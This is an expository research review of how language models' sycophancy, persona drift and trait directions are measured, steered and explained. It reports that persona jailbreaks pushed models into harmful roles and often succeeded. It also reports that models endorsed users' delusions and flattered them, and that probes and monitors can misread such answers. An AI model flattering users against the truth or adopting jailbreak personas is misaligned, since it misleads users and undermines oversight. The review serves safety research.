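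The latest user message predicted 53–77% of the variance in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variance in how far that answer had moved from the previous one. If each message pushed the model a certain distance from its previous position, the message should have predicted the movement better than the position. The position therefore seems to depend mainly on the latest message. However, each simulated user wrote in response to the conversation so far, so the latest message also reflects earlier turns.

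Drift can also reverse. In one conversation, Qwen's activations moved far from the default after a jailbreak prompt to act as a broker of inside information. They returned to the usual range after several requests for ordinary explanations. In half of its sampled answers, Qwen then refused to help obtain a fake passport, though it had consistently given unethical advice earlier.

Distance from the default assistant predicts harmful behavior only moderately. The researchers had each model answer an unrelated question in one of the 275 roles and then asked it something harmful. The position of the first answer correlated with the rate of harmful second answers at 0.39 to 0.52, which corresponds to 15–27% of the variance. The angel and the demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. Explaining what a model does after it drifts therefore also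 requires knowing which role it is playing.

### Limiting activations along the axis

Lu and colleagues also tested whether holding a model near its default would prevent harm. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum τ for an activation's component along the axis:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the activation and *v* is the axis, scaled to length 1. Suppose *v* = (1, 0) and τ = 2. The activation (0.5, 3) becomes (2, 3), while (4, 3) stays the same because its component along the axis is already above 2.

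They set τ at roughly the default assistant's average position and applied the cap at 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama. On 1,100 jailbreak prompts that told the model to adopt a harmful persona, the rate of harmful answers fell by nearly 60%. These jailbreaks succeeded 65–89% of the time without the cap, so roughly a quarter to just over a third still worked with it. Performance did not fall on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers used the same tests to choose among many settings, so the result may be slightly optimistic.

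With the cap in place, Qwen stopped endorsing the user's belief about a machine mind and instead encouraged healthier behavior. This is promising for sycophancy, but it comes from replaying one conversation with the user's messages fixed. The large-scale tests measured harmful answers, so they could miss sycophancy that a judge would not call harmful, such as flattery of a user's essay.

### Directions that change with the role

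The Assistant Axis measures how far a model has moved from the standard assistant, but not whether a trait direction still works after that move. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* tests this by re-extracting trait vectors while the model is prompted to play different personas. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness depended materially on the persona, and the differences were consistent across traits and personas. They also corresponded to differences in how the model responded to steering and how well probes worked. The paper concludes that probes and steering vectors may work less well as a model moves away from the standard assistant, which is when monitoring most needs to be reliable.

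Part of the difference between vectors may come from the text, since an assertive pirate and an assertive judge use different words, and a difference of means also picks up those words. The forum post *i and thou turning the mirror on the machine* reports a related result with identical content. The vector for a trait expressed by the model was nearly at right angles to the vector for the same trait expressed by the user, and repeated estimates were too stable for noise to explain the gap.

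A model's representation of truth can also change with its role, which matters for any detector that checks for agreement with claims the model represents as false. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on Gemma 3 27B's activations to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. Their training data included conversations in which the user declared "opposite day" and asked for reversed answers, to keep the classifier from tracking whichever answer the instructions called for.

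Lampinen and colleagues then replayed a conversation in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually claims to be a god. Its representations of general science questions hardly changed. On questions about chakras, the classifier scored false answers as more factual than true ones, and the model's accuracy fell from 77.8% to zero. When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the representations flipped each time the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect. The researchers take these results as a sign that the representations adapt to the role the model is playing and don't record a lasting change in belief.

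Steering could also have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. But the study covers only a few conversations, and its classifier read activations after the answer had appeared, so the results cannot show that these representations produced the answer. Even so, a truth probe might well score a sycophantic endorsement of a user's delusion as sincere.

Some directions carry over between roles. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, trained a probe to predict which of two tasks the default assistant would choose, then applied it to other personas. An evil persona's preferences correlated with the assistant's at −0.146, so a probe that had learned only the assistant's preferences should have made predictions that correlated slightly negatively with the evil persona's choices. The actual correlation was +0.243. In Gemma-3-27B,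 steering toward one task and away from the other raised the chance of choosing the first from about 5% to about 95%, averaged over six personas. The probe's direction seems to represent something like "favored by the current character".

The same direction can therefore affect behavior differently depending on the persona. In open-ended answers, adding it made the evil persona more evil and a contrarian persona more contrarian, but it did not make the default assistant measurably more evil. A direction that strengthens whatever the current character tends to do might increase sycophancy in a flattering companion and reduce it in a skeptic. However, the probe barely transferred between the default Qwen-3.5-122B and a version that Gilg and colleagues describe as a fine-tuned sadist, so a character created by training may use different representations from one created by a prompt.

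### Steering with a role instead of the trait

If sycophancy depends on the character a model plays, changing the character should change the sycophancy. Kelkar and colleagues tested this by comparing a sycophancy vector with role vectors from Lu and colleagues' library. The sycophancy vector comes from contrastive activation addition on about 2,000 labeled question pairs. Each role vector is the model's average activation in that role minus its average as the default assistant, computed without examples of sycophancy. They tested the vectors on 300 questions about philosophical opinions.

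Steering toward the Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge roles had, on average, 68% of the sycophancy vector's effect on the log-odds in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B. In Gemma, the Skeptic vector lowered the rate of sycophantic answers by 9.6 percentage points, slightly more than the sycophancy vector's 8.9. But Gemma's rate was only 59.7% before steering, so both vectors left it near the 50% expected from guessing.

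The role vectors were nearly at right angles to the sycophancy direction, with cosine similarities below 0.17 in absolute value. In Gemma, the small overlap pointed toward sycophancy. But directions nearly at right angles can still push a model toward the same answer, as with the factual and opinion vectors in Llama.

These results could mean that sycophancy depends on the character the model is playing. A skeptic disagrees more than an assistant does, so moving the model toward a skeptic would also reduce agreement. Kelkar and colleagues cite Shah and colleagues, who found correlations of up to 0.87 between a persona's agreeableness and its sycophancy. In Gemma, the critical roles reduced sycophancy by 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations more than the average random vector did, so the effect there is unlikely to come only from disturbing the model.

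The test might also respond to many kinds of intervention, whatever character they represent. In Qwen, as described earlier, random vectors reduced sycophancy so much that the role vectors and the targeted vector barely stood out from them. The roles' names were also a poor guide to their effects. Steering Gemma toward Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator changed the log-odds by an average of only +0.03, though such characters should agree more. To reduce sycophancy with the Scientist and Contrarian vectors, the researchers had to steer toward these roles in Gemma but away from them in Qwen.

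The Gemma results for the agreeable roles show that moving from the default assistant to an average role does not reduce sycophancy by itself. Every role vector includes this step, which is the Assistant Axis in reverse, so if it were enough, steering toward Peacekeeper should have reduced sycophancy too. The particular character therefore probably matters in Gemma, but the Qwen results can't separate the character's effect from that of a general disturbance.

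In these experiments, steering the model away from the default assistant reduced its agreement with users' philosophical opinions, whereas activation capping, which holds the model near the default, stopped it from endorsing a delusion. Sycophancy therefore doesn't lie at one end of the Assistant Axis. The default assistant has its own tendency to agree, and some of the characters the model drifts into have a stronger or different one.

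### Separating the model from the situation

Before attributing a tendency to a model or a persona, researchers need to know how much of it comes from the situation. *Machine individuality* (2026) uses a suitable formula for ratings of words by different models. With situations in place of words, it becomes:

*y* = μ + *s*ᵢ + *m*ⱼ + *c*ᵢⱼ + ε

Here μ is the overall average, *s*ᵢ is the effect of situation *i* on all models, and *m*ⱼ is the general tendency of model *j*. The interaction *c*ᵢⱼ is whatever is particular to that model in that situation, and ε is the variation between repeated answers. Suppose two models have these rates of sycophancy:

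| | Factual pushback | Emotional distress |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 70% |
| Model B | 30% | 50% |

Both models average 40%, so their general tendencies are the same. Distress adds 20 points to that average and factual pushback subtracts 20. The remaining 10 points in each cell come from the interaction between the model and the type of pushback, which is the only difference between the models. An explanation of how distress affects language models in general would not account for that difference.

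Studies that leave out the interaction between persona and scenario can make the persona look unimportant. In *Measure what Matters* (2025), the scenario accounted for 38.9% of the variance in answers to situational judgment tests and the persona for only 3.75%. The remaining variance combined noise with the effects of particular personas in particular scenarios, so the paper treats the persona's share as a lower bound. In people, according to Harry and colleagues, stable differences between individuals typically account for 20–40% of the variance in Big Five behavior.

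Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, did measure interactions. They had GPT-5.2 hold conversations as a chat partner, a salesperson or a customer, with or without an instruction to show a high level of a personality trait. Another model rated the trait in each conversation. The table gives the estimated share of variance each factor explained in the English conversations.

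| Rated trait | Personality instruction | Role | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Extraversion | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Agreeableness | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Neuroticism | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The instruction to be neurotic worked in every role, but the effect of the instruction to be conscientious depended heavily on the role. For agreeableness, the trait closest to sycophancy, neither the instruction nor the role mattered much. When Nagao and colleagues varied the style of expression instead of the role, an emotional or rational style explained 45% of the variance and the personality instruction explained 10%. A vector that appears to make a model more agreeable might therefore mainly make it sound more emotional. These results depend on which roles and styles the researchers chose, and the agreeableness scores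 from two judge models correlated only moderately (0.50).

The software around a model can also affect the traits it expresses. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models a personality questionnaire after describing a location or a life event. GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness score typically fell by about 2 points on a scale that goes up to 60. When the same model ran in AutoGen, an agent framework, the score fell by nearly 20 points in several locations. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that questionnaire answers can differ from behavior, but identical weights evidently don't guarantee an identical pattern across situations. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) cites earlier work in which models expressed a personality more consistently in structured tasks than in open-ended conversation.

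In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) looked for a trait's features by writing pairs of reactions to the same situation, one high and one low in the trait, so that effects of the situation shared by both would cancel. In a distilled DeepSeek model, the feature they selected for agreeableness was active in 202 of 500 agreeable reactions and 45 of 500 disagreeable ones. After a thorough rewording, the counts were 224 and 64. Steering with the selected features shifted the model's advice in both directions on a separate set of situations. This is the best evidence here for a trait representation that works beyond the situations used to find it. But the trait score is an average over situations, which could again hide opposite effects.

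### The trait, the persona or the rule that selects it

Harry and Feng, whose formula splits behavior into a stable level, a response to the situation and noise, extend it in a way that helps decide what to explain. They designed the extended version for simulating people:

*Y* = *f*(τ, *I*, *X*) + ε

The new term *I* is the identity that the situation *X* brings out, such as parent or employee. A separate rule selects *I* from *X* and the person's stable attributes, τ. The paper's simulations reproduced some human patterns and missed others, so the scheme is more a way to organize evidence than an established theory. Under this scheme, a language model's weights stay fixed, the conversation selects a persona, and the persona and the latest message together shape the answer.

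On this view, a model's rate of sycophancy in a context is the average of its personas' rates in that context, weighted by how likely the context is to elicit each persona. Suppose the default assistant endorses a delusion 10% of the time and a devoted companion endorses it 90% of the time. If long emotional conversations turn the model into the companion half the time, the overall rate is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 90% = 50%. Removing sycophancy only from the default assistant would lower the rate to 45%, while preventing the change of persona would lower it to 10%. Real personas probably lie on a continuum, but the same reasoning applies.

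The trait alone is the right unit only if its direction has the same effect under every persona, and the evidence that trait vectors and truth representations change counts against assuming that. The persona alone is too coarse, as the angel and the demon show, and researchers can't yet predict a persona's sycophancy from its name. The selection rule matters most in long, emotional or self-reflective conversations, where the user's latest message predicts much of the model's position on the Assistant Axis. It matters much less for short questions about opinions. Qwen 3 32B sided with the user on 84% of Kelkar and colleagues' questions without any steering or long conversation to draw it out of character, so for those questions researchers need to explain the default assistant's own tendency to agree.

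## What would show that a mechanism explains the whole trait?

Researchers who look for the mechanism behind sycophancy usually end up with a candidate, such as a direction, a feature or a few attention heads. They may then write that it "encodes", "controls" or "drives" sycophancy. Those verbs don't distinguish between four claims of increasing strength, and evidence for one claim doesn't establish the next. The weakest is that the trait can be read from the mechanism's activity. A stronger claim is that changing the mechanism changes the trait, and a stronger one still is that removing the mechanism removes the trait. The strongest is that the mechanism is what normally produces the trait, in conversations where nobody has intervened on the model.

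### The causal ladder

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort such claims with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It places causal questions on a ladder with three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. Their running example is refusal, but the same questions apply to sycophancy:

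| Rung | Question | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations at some layer predict whether the answer will be sycophantic? | Whether the model uses them to produce the answer |
| Intervention | Does changing a direction alter the rate of sycophantic answers over a set of prompts? | Whether other mechanisms do the same, and whether the effect extends to other prompts |
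| Counterfactual | A user said that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model agreed. Would it have answered 6 without this direction? | Whether the same is true of any other prompt |

Joshi and colleagues also ask researchers to state their estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question if they could compute it. For a probe, the estimand is how well activations predict the trait, and for a steering experiment it is how much steering changes the trait's rate. If a paper measures the first but draws a conclusion about the second, its method and claim have different estimands.

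In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the method supported. The count depends on how readers interpret words like "encodes", and the researchers blame the field's unsettled vocabulary more than unreliable findings.

A natural way to measure sycophancy is *D*, the average change in how often the model gives an answer once the user has endorsed it. To find how much of *D* a mechanism explains, researchers can estimate how much *D* shrinks when the mechanism can no longer respond to the user's view.

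A researcher can test a counterfactual about a language model by rerunning the same prompt with one component changed, but the result depends on the replacement. The researcher might set a direction to zero, to its average, or to its value on the same prompt without the user's opinion, and the model may respond differently to each change. Only the last comes close to showing what the model would have said if the user's opinion had not affected that component. Joshi and colleagues treat it as an open question when such replacements give a true counterfactual.

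### Sufficiency, necessity and specificity

Activation patching, which replaces part of a model's activation with the corresponding part from another run, can test whether a mechanism is sufficient or necessary to shift the model toward the user's answer. To test sufficiency, the researcher takes a prompt without the user's view and patches in the mechanism's activity from the version with it. If the model now gives the user's answer, the mechanism is enough to produce the shift under those conditions. To test necessity, the researcher keeps the user's view in the prompt and patches in the mechanism's activity from the version without it. If the model still gives the user's answer, the mechanism wasn't necessary for the shift.

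The two tests can give different results. In the earlier subtraction example, the user's suggestion raised the rate of a wrong answer from 20% to 70%. Suppose patching a mechanism in raises the rate from 20% to 65%, which is 45 of the 50 points, but patching it out lowers the rate only from 70% to 60%. The mechanism can produce nearly the whole shift, but most of the shift remains without it. Jain and colleagues' directions for flattery behaved this way.

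Joshi and colleagues define necessity more strictly: a component is necessary for the output on a particular input if that output would have been different without it. An average drop after ablation is weaker evidence, since it may come entirely from a few prompts.

A mechanism must also be specific, meaning that intervening on it should leave other behavior unchanged. Zeroing an entire layer would remove sycophancy by removing coherent answers, so the layer would pass a test of necessity without explaining sycophancy. The provocative feature that OpenAI's researchers found is a less extreme case, because it increases malice as well as validation. To measure specificity, researchers have to choose which behaviors should stay the same. Agreement with true claims clearly should, but it is less clear whether praise should. If agreement and praise have separate directions, as Vennemeyer and colleagues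 concluded, a mechanism that leaves praise unchanged is specific to agreement but covers only part of sycophancy.

### Coverage

Coverage is how much of the trait a mechanism accounts for over all the kinds of input on which the trait occurs. Suppose a researcher measures sycophancy on three equally large groups of prompts, then ablates a mechanism and measures again:

| | Arithmetic | Opinions | Users' own writing | Mean |
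|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 60% | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| After ablation | 0% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Share of the trait removed | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Ablating the mechanism removes all of the sycophancy on arithmetic and none on opinions or writing. The mean still halves, so a reader who saw only the mean could conclude that the mechanism explains half of the model's sycophancy. Another mechanism might lower the three rates to 30%, 15% and 15%. This would also reduce the mean from 40% to 20%, but the mechanism would account for half of the trait in every group. Researchers would need a new explanation for opinions and writing in the first case, and in the second they would need to find what causes the other half in all three groups.

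The share removed depends on the mix of prompts, as the mean does. It would be 18% if arithmetic made up a tenth of the prompts and 89% if it made up four fifths, with the other two groups splitting the rest equally. A mean can also hide increases on some prompts, as it does with anti-steerable inputs, where steering has the opposite of its intended effect.

A table of groups covers only the kinds of prompt that someone thought to include. Joshi and colleagues describe a common gap between evidence and claims, in which researchers find that behavior is sensitive to a mechanism on particular inputs and conclude that the mechanism plays a role in the model's behavior generally. They recommend borrowing from the theory of transportability, which specifies when a causal effect measured in one setting should hold in another. For a direct test, researchers could hold back a whole kind of prompt.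 They could identify the mechanism using arithmetic and opinions, predict how removing it will change the model's comments on users' writing, and then run that experiment. Holding back a random tenth of the arithmetic prompts would be much less informative.

### Backup pathways and artificial ones

Removing one mechanism at a time can give the wrong answer even with a good set of prompts. Suppose a model is sycophantic 60% of the time, and that two mechanisms, A and B, are involved. The results of ablation depend on how they combine:

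| | Without A | Without B | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| The model needs both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the first row, each mechanism appears to explain none of the trait, though together they explain all of it. In the second, each appears to explain 100%, so the shares add up to 200%. Ablating one mechanism at a time therefore can't show how much of a trait each one explains unless the mechanisms act independently.

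*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls the first case overdetermination and argues that it is common in neural networks because they contain many redundant pathways. It cites work by McGrath and colleagues on the "hydra effect", in which other parts of a network compensate for an ablated one. If a backup is inactive until the main pathway fails, studying the intact model won't reveal it. In the coverage example, the ablated mechanism might normally produce the sycophancy about opinions too, and a backup might keep the rate at 30% after the ablation.

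Ablating components together can expose a backup, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A hundred candidate heads form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Checking whether other components become more active after an ablation takes less compute and would suggest where to look for backups.

The opposite error is to create the behavior by a route the model never uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites Makelov and colleagues, who found that patching a subspace of the activations can do this. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first records the user's view, as 1 for answer A and −1 for answer B, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on every real prompt, though changing it would affect later layers. The user's view affects the answer through some other part of the model.

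Suppose a researcher tests the direction (1, 1). Activations from the two kinds of prompt project onto it with opposite signs, so the projection predicts the user's view perfectly. Patching the component along this direction from a B prompt into an A prompt turns (1, 0) into (0, −1), and ablating the direction turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5). Both interventions change the second coordinate, so either may change the answer. The direction can therefore pass tests of reading, steering and removal without playing any part in the model's ordinary behavior.

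The error is detectable because no real prompt produces a second coordinate of −1. Researchers can check whether their interventions keep activations within the range that ordinary prompts produce. Adding a large multiple of a steering vector is especially likely to push activations outside that range. The effect of such an intervention shows what the model can be made to do, but is poor evidence of what it normally does.

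### Different steering vectors with the same effect

Even an intervention of normal size may not single out one direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that for any steering vector, infinitely many others have the same effect. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if only one value fits the evidence. Hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well form an equivalence class.

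Their argument uses the Jacobian *J*, the matrix of slopes that relates small changes in the activation to changes in the output logits. Adding α*v* to the activation changes the logits by about α*Jv*. If some other vector *v*₀ has no effect on the logits, so that *Jv*₀ = 0, then

*J*(*v* + *v*₀) = *Jv* + *Jv*₀ = *Jv*

and *v* + *v*₀ steers the model exactly as *v* does. For example, if the logits depended only on the first of two coordinates, the vectors (2, 0), (2, 5) and (2, −40) would all have the same effect, although they point in very different directions.

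The algebra is correct for small changes on a single prompt. But *J* differs from prompt to prompt, so a vector with no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. The equivalence holds for a whole trait only if *v*₀ has no effect on any prompt, which the proof assumes but doesn't show.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They did not test sycophancy. They built each vector from 50 pairs of prompts, then made an altered version by adding a random vector of length 1 at right angles to it. They compared the two versions on 100 new prompts, using classifiers to score the answers for the trait. The average difference was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Differences below 0.2 are usually considered negligible. If the original vectors were much longer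 than 1, though, the addition would barely have changed their direction.

A second experiment compared directions that differed much more, the difference of means and the main principal component of the same activations. Their cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores never differed by more than about 0.25 standard deviations. In a third experiment, which varied the topic and genre of the prompts, some differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7. The researchers attribute these to noisy classifiers, but it is hard to call the results equivalent when they differ that much.

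The logits are more informative, and they don't support the strong version of the claim. In Qwen, steering toward formality moved the logits by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of equal length moved them by a further 40.9. For truthfulness, the added vector moved them more than the steering had. The altered vectors therefore produced similar trait scores but different outputs.

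Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that adding the perpendicular vector changed the logits less than replacing the steering vector with a random one, but simple geometry predicts this. Adding a perpendicular vector of length |*v*| moves the activation by |*v*|, while swapping *v* for a random vector of the same length moves it by about √2|*v*|. If the model were equally sensitive in every direction, the ratio of the first logit change to the second would be about 0.71. The five ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73 in Qwen. They were between 0.47 and 0.68 in Llama, which is some evidence of relatively inert directions in that model.

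If two vectors change a model's sycophancy score equally, researchers can't tell from the score which of them, if either, the model uses. They can narrow the choice by checking which direction the activations vary along when the model gives in to users, and by comparing the vectors' effects on everything else in the output.

### Several circuits for one behavior

The same ambiguity affects more detailed explanations. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out some behavior. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests would single out one circuit, using networks small enough to check every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could build XOR from simpler steps in more than one way, such as "A or B, but not both" or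 "A without B, or B without A".

In a network that computes XOR, researchers found many different circuits that reproduced the network's behavior without error. They also found several valid ways to assign logical steps to the neurons in each circuit. They then searched the network for two candidate algorithms. Their test changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the matching change in the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each in several places in the network. More test inputs would not have helped, because XOR has only four possible inputs.

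We can't tell from networks this small how often the problem arises in language models, but larger networks have more redundancy. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two research groups, Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues, who studied the same larger network on the same algorithmic task. Each group proposed an explanation that looked valid, but the two explanations are inconsistent with each other.

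Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose choosing between rival explanations by qualities such as simplicity, success on new data, and how well an explanation ties observations together. They define the last of these, co-explanation, as

log [ *P*(all observations | *E*) / product of *P*(each observation | *E*) ]

for an explanation *E*. Suppose users make a false claim about arithmetic and then a doubtful claim about politics, and that the model gives in to each half the time. An account with two unrelated causes gives a probability of ¼ to each of the four possible outcomes. An account with one shared cause, either on or off for a whole conversation, gives ½ to giving in twice and ½ to giving in never. If the model always does one or the other, the shared-cause account gains a factor of 2 with every conversation, or about 1,000 after ten. This favors a single mechanism for the trait over a list of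 separate ones, provided that the behaviors really do occur together.

Such criteria won't always leave only one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that many incompatible circuits remain even when circuits must be both accurate and as small as possible. It also constructs a case in which two minimal explanations are mirror images, so no preference for simplicity could decide between them.

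### The dead salmon

The paper takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using standard analyses, they found regions of its brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs. They had tested a great many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

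Interpretability methods can produce similar results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* took BERT, an older language model, with random weights and no training, and recorded its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews. A probe still predicted whether a review was positive with better than chance accuracy. The paper divides the ways in which such findings go wrong into four failure modes, which sycophancy research could share:

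| Failure mode | Example from a study of sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Estimation error | The vector changes a lot with a new sample of prompts, or the best of 1,000 features looks good by luck |
| Misspecification | The researcher considers only single directions, and no single direction fits the trait well |
| Non-identifiability | Two different sets of attention heads account for the same answers equally well |
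| Mismatch between estimand and claim | A probe can read deference from the activations, and the paper reports that the model uses it to choose an answer |

Larger samples and corrections for multiple tests reduce estimation error, but they can't show which of two equally good explanations is right. To decide between them, the paper recommends either restricting the kinds of explanation allowed or asking questions that better distinguish them, usually with more targeted interventions.

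It also recommends repeating the analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights. A result counts as a discovery only if it is clearly stronger in the trained network. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. This control is useful for probes because even an untrained network preserves some information about its input words. If sycophantic answers often contain "you are absolutely right", a probe could detect those words in a network that has learned nothing about agreement.

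A randomized network is less useful for testing whether a direction controls sycophancy, because it can't hold a conversation. The paper itself calls beating one a low bar. Other controls in the paper work better for this test, such as shuffling the labels before building the vector, randomizing a single block of layers, or using a partly trained version of the same model.

Its more ambitious proposal is to treat an explanation as a simplified model of the network that must answer a stated set of causal questions. The researcher specifies the questions *q* and how often each is asked, the kinds of explanation allowed, and a measure of error. The score of an explanation *e* is

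*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of the error between *e*'s answer and the network's actual behavior

In the coverage example, the researcher could ask what the rate of sycophancy in each group will be after ablation. If the explanation is that the mechanism produces all of the model's sycophancy, the predicted rates are 0%, 0% and 0%. The actual rates are 0% for arithmetic and 30% for each of the other two groups, so the average error is 20 percentage points. If the explanation is that the mechanism produces only sycophancy about arithmetic, all three predictions are correct and the error is zero. Both explanations would have had zero error if the researcher had asked only about arithmetic. Removing questions can never separate explanations that answer all of them correctly, and it can make a weak explanation look as good as a strong one. The paper lets researchers choose their questions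 but requires them to report the choice.

### Calculating the average without sampling

All of these tests involve running the model on some prompts and assuming that it behaves similarly on others of the same kind. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, wants explanations that don't rely on this assumption. ARC's *Competing with sampling* requires an explanation to let an algorithm calculate a network's average output from the network's structure, at least as accurately as sampling could in the same computing time. For sycophancy, that average would be *Q*, the judge's mean score over the distribution of interest, so the calculation would have to cover the judge as well as the model.

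ARC's simplest example is a detector that flags an output only when three conditions all hold. Suppose each holds on one input in a million, and the network's structure shows that they are independent. The probability of a flag is then 10⁻¹⁸. Confirming this by sampling flags directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million.

ARC calls a method mechanistic if it never assumes that unseen behavior resembles behavior already seen. Suppose a simple argument from a network's structure suggests an average output of zero, but the output is 1 on all 100 inputs checked. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic method can adjust the estimate of zero only for the inputs checked, so with 2ⁿ possible inputs its estimate is 100/2ⁿ until someone explains why the output is always 1. By this standard, observing a hundred sycophantic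 answers justifies looking for an explanation but doesn't provide one.

Someone could cheat by writing the average into the explanation. ARC therefore requires accurate answers, on average, over many randomly chosen contexts, which makes a form of coverage part of the standard. An account of sycophancy that gave only the overall rate of 40% would fail if it also had to give the rates for arithmetic, opinions and users' writing. But ARC does not require that people can understand the explanation, which might be as large as the network itself.

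So far, the method works well on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies MLPs with random weights and normally distributed inputs. The method calculates how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer, without running any input through the network. This can be simple for one unit. If its input follows a standard normal distribution and it replaces negative values with zero, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. In a whole network, the units are correlated and their distributions are no longer exactly normal, so the method also tracks covariances and higher-order corrections.

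For a fixed depth and a small enough target error, the method is provably faster than sampling by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It did even better with two hidden layers, but with eight, its most detailed version did worse than sampling. The advantage was greatest for rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, the method's typical error was under 30% for events with a probability of roughly one in 570,000, which that many samples would almost always miss.

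Estimation is much harder for trained networks than for random ones. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains that training can make specific higher-order patterns important, and the present method can't identify which ones to track. ARC hopes to record such structure as it forms during training. An ARC researcher writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. AIcrowd, which runs a contest with ARC on estimating the activations of random networks, calls developing methods for trained ones "remarkably hard".

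Researchers have studied rare outputs in trained language models, but only in small ones. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared methods that search for inputs that produce a rare output with methods that extrapolate from the model's logits. Searching worked better, and both beat ordinary sampling. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied models with one, two and four layers and events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest events, searching often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero, while the main extrapolation method tended to overestimate the probability.

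Their own method breaks a rare event into less rare steps. For example, if there are six successive thresholds and a tenth of the activations that reach each one pass it, the probability of passing all six is one in a million. This method was generally less biased, but the method that overestimates did better when the scoring heavily penalized underestimates. In all of this work, the event is a particular token becoming the model's top choice, which is far simpler to specify than a sycophantic answer.

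Compact proofs apply a similar standard but also provide a guarantee. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) studied one-layer transformers without MLP layers, trained to find the largest of several numbers, and proved lower bounds on their accuracy. Running a model on every input would prove such a bound, but four numbers between 0 and 63 already give about 17 million combinations. Understanding how the model works can shorten the proof by replacing many of these checks with a general argument. If the explanation is wrong or incomplete, the short proof gives a weaker bound, so the quality of the bound can be used to grade the explanation. The main obstacle was that small errors without any apparent structure added up, and the bound had to allow for them being as harmful as possible.

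Sycophancy adds two difficulties that better mathematics alone won't remove. The calculation requires a precise definition of a sycophantic answer, and judges and experts still disagree about that. It also requires information about what users write. No analysis of the weights can show how often people state false beliefs about arithmetic, and *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* accepts that such facts have to come from samples. It argues that this is safe because training may have shaped the model to look good to its developers, but nothing has shaped users' questions that way.

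### When a partial account is enough

No explanation of sycophancy comes close to meeting this standard, and many researchers doubt that they need one that does. Joshi and colleagues describe the pragmatic view of Nanda and colleagues, who judge interpretability by whether it succeeds on well-chosen practical tasks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also argues that a network has no single correct explanation, because the right explanation depends on what it will be used for. Méloux and colleagues suggest that several incompatible explanations may be acceptable if they are needed only for prediction or control.

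Different uses require different evidence. A monitor that flags sycophantic answers for review needs only a direction that is reliably associated with sycophancy, whether or not that direction affects the answer. Steering needs a direction that changes the trait, and any member of an equivalence class will work if its side effects are acceptable. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may require identifying only the right group of dimensions, while editing a particular piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual elements within that group.

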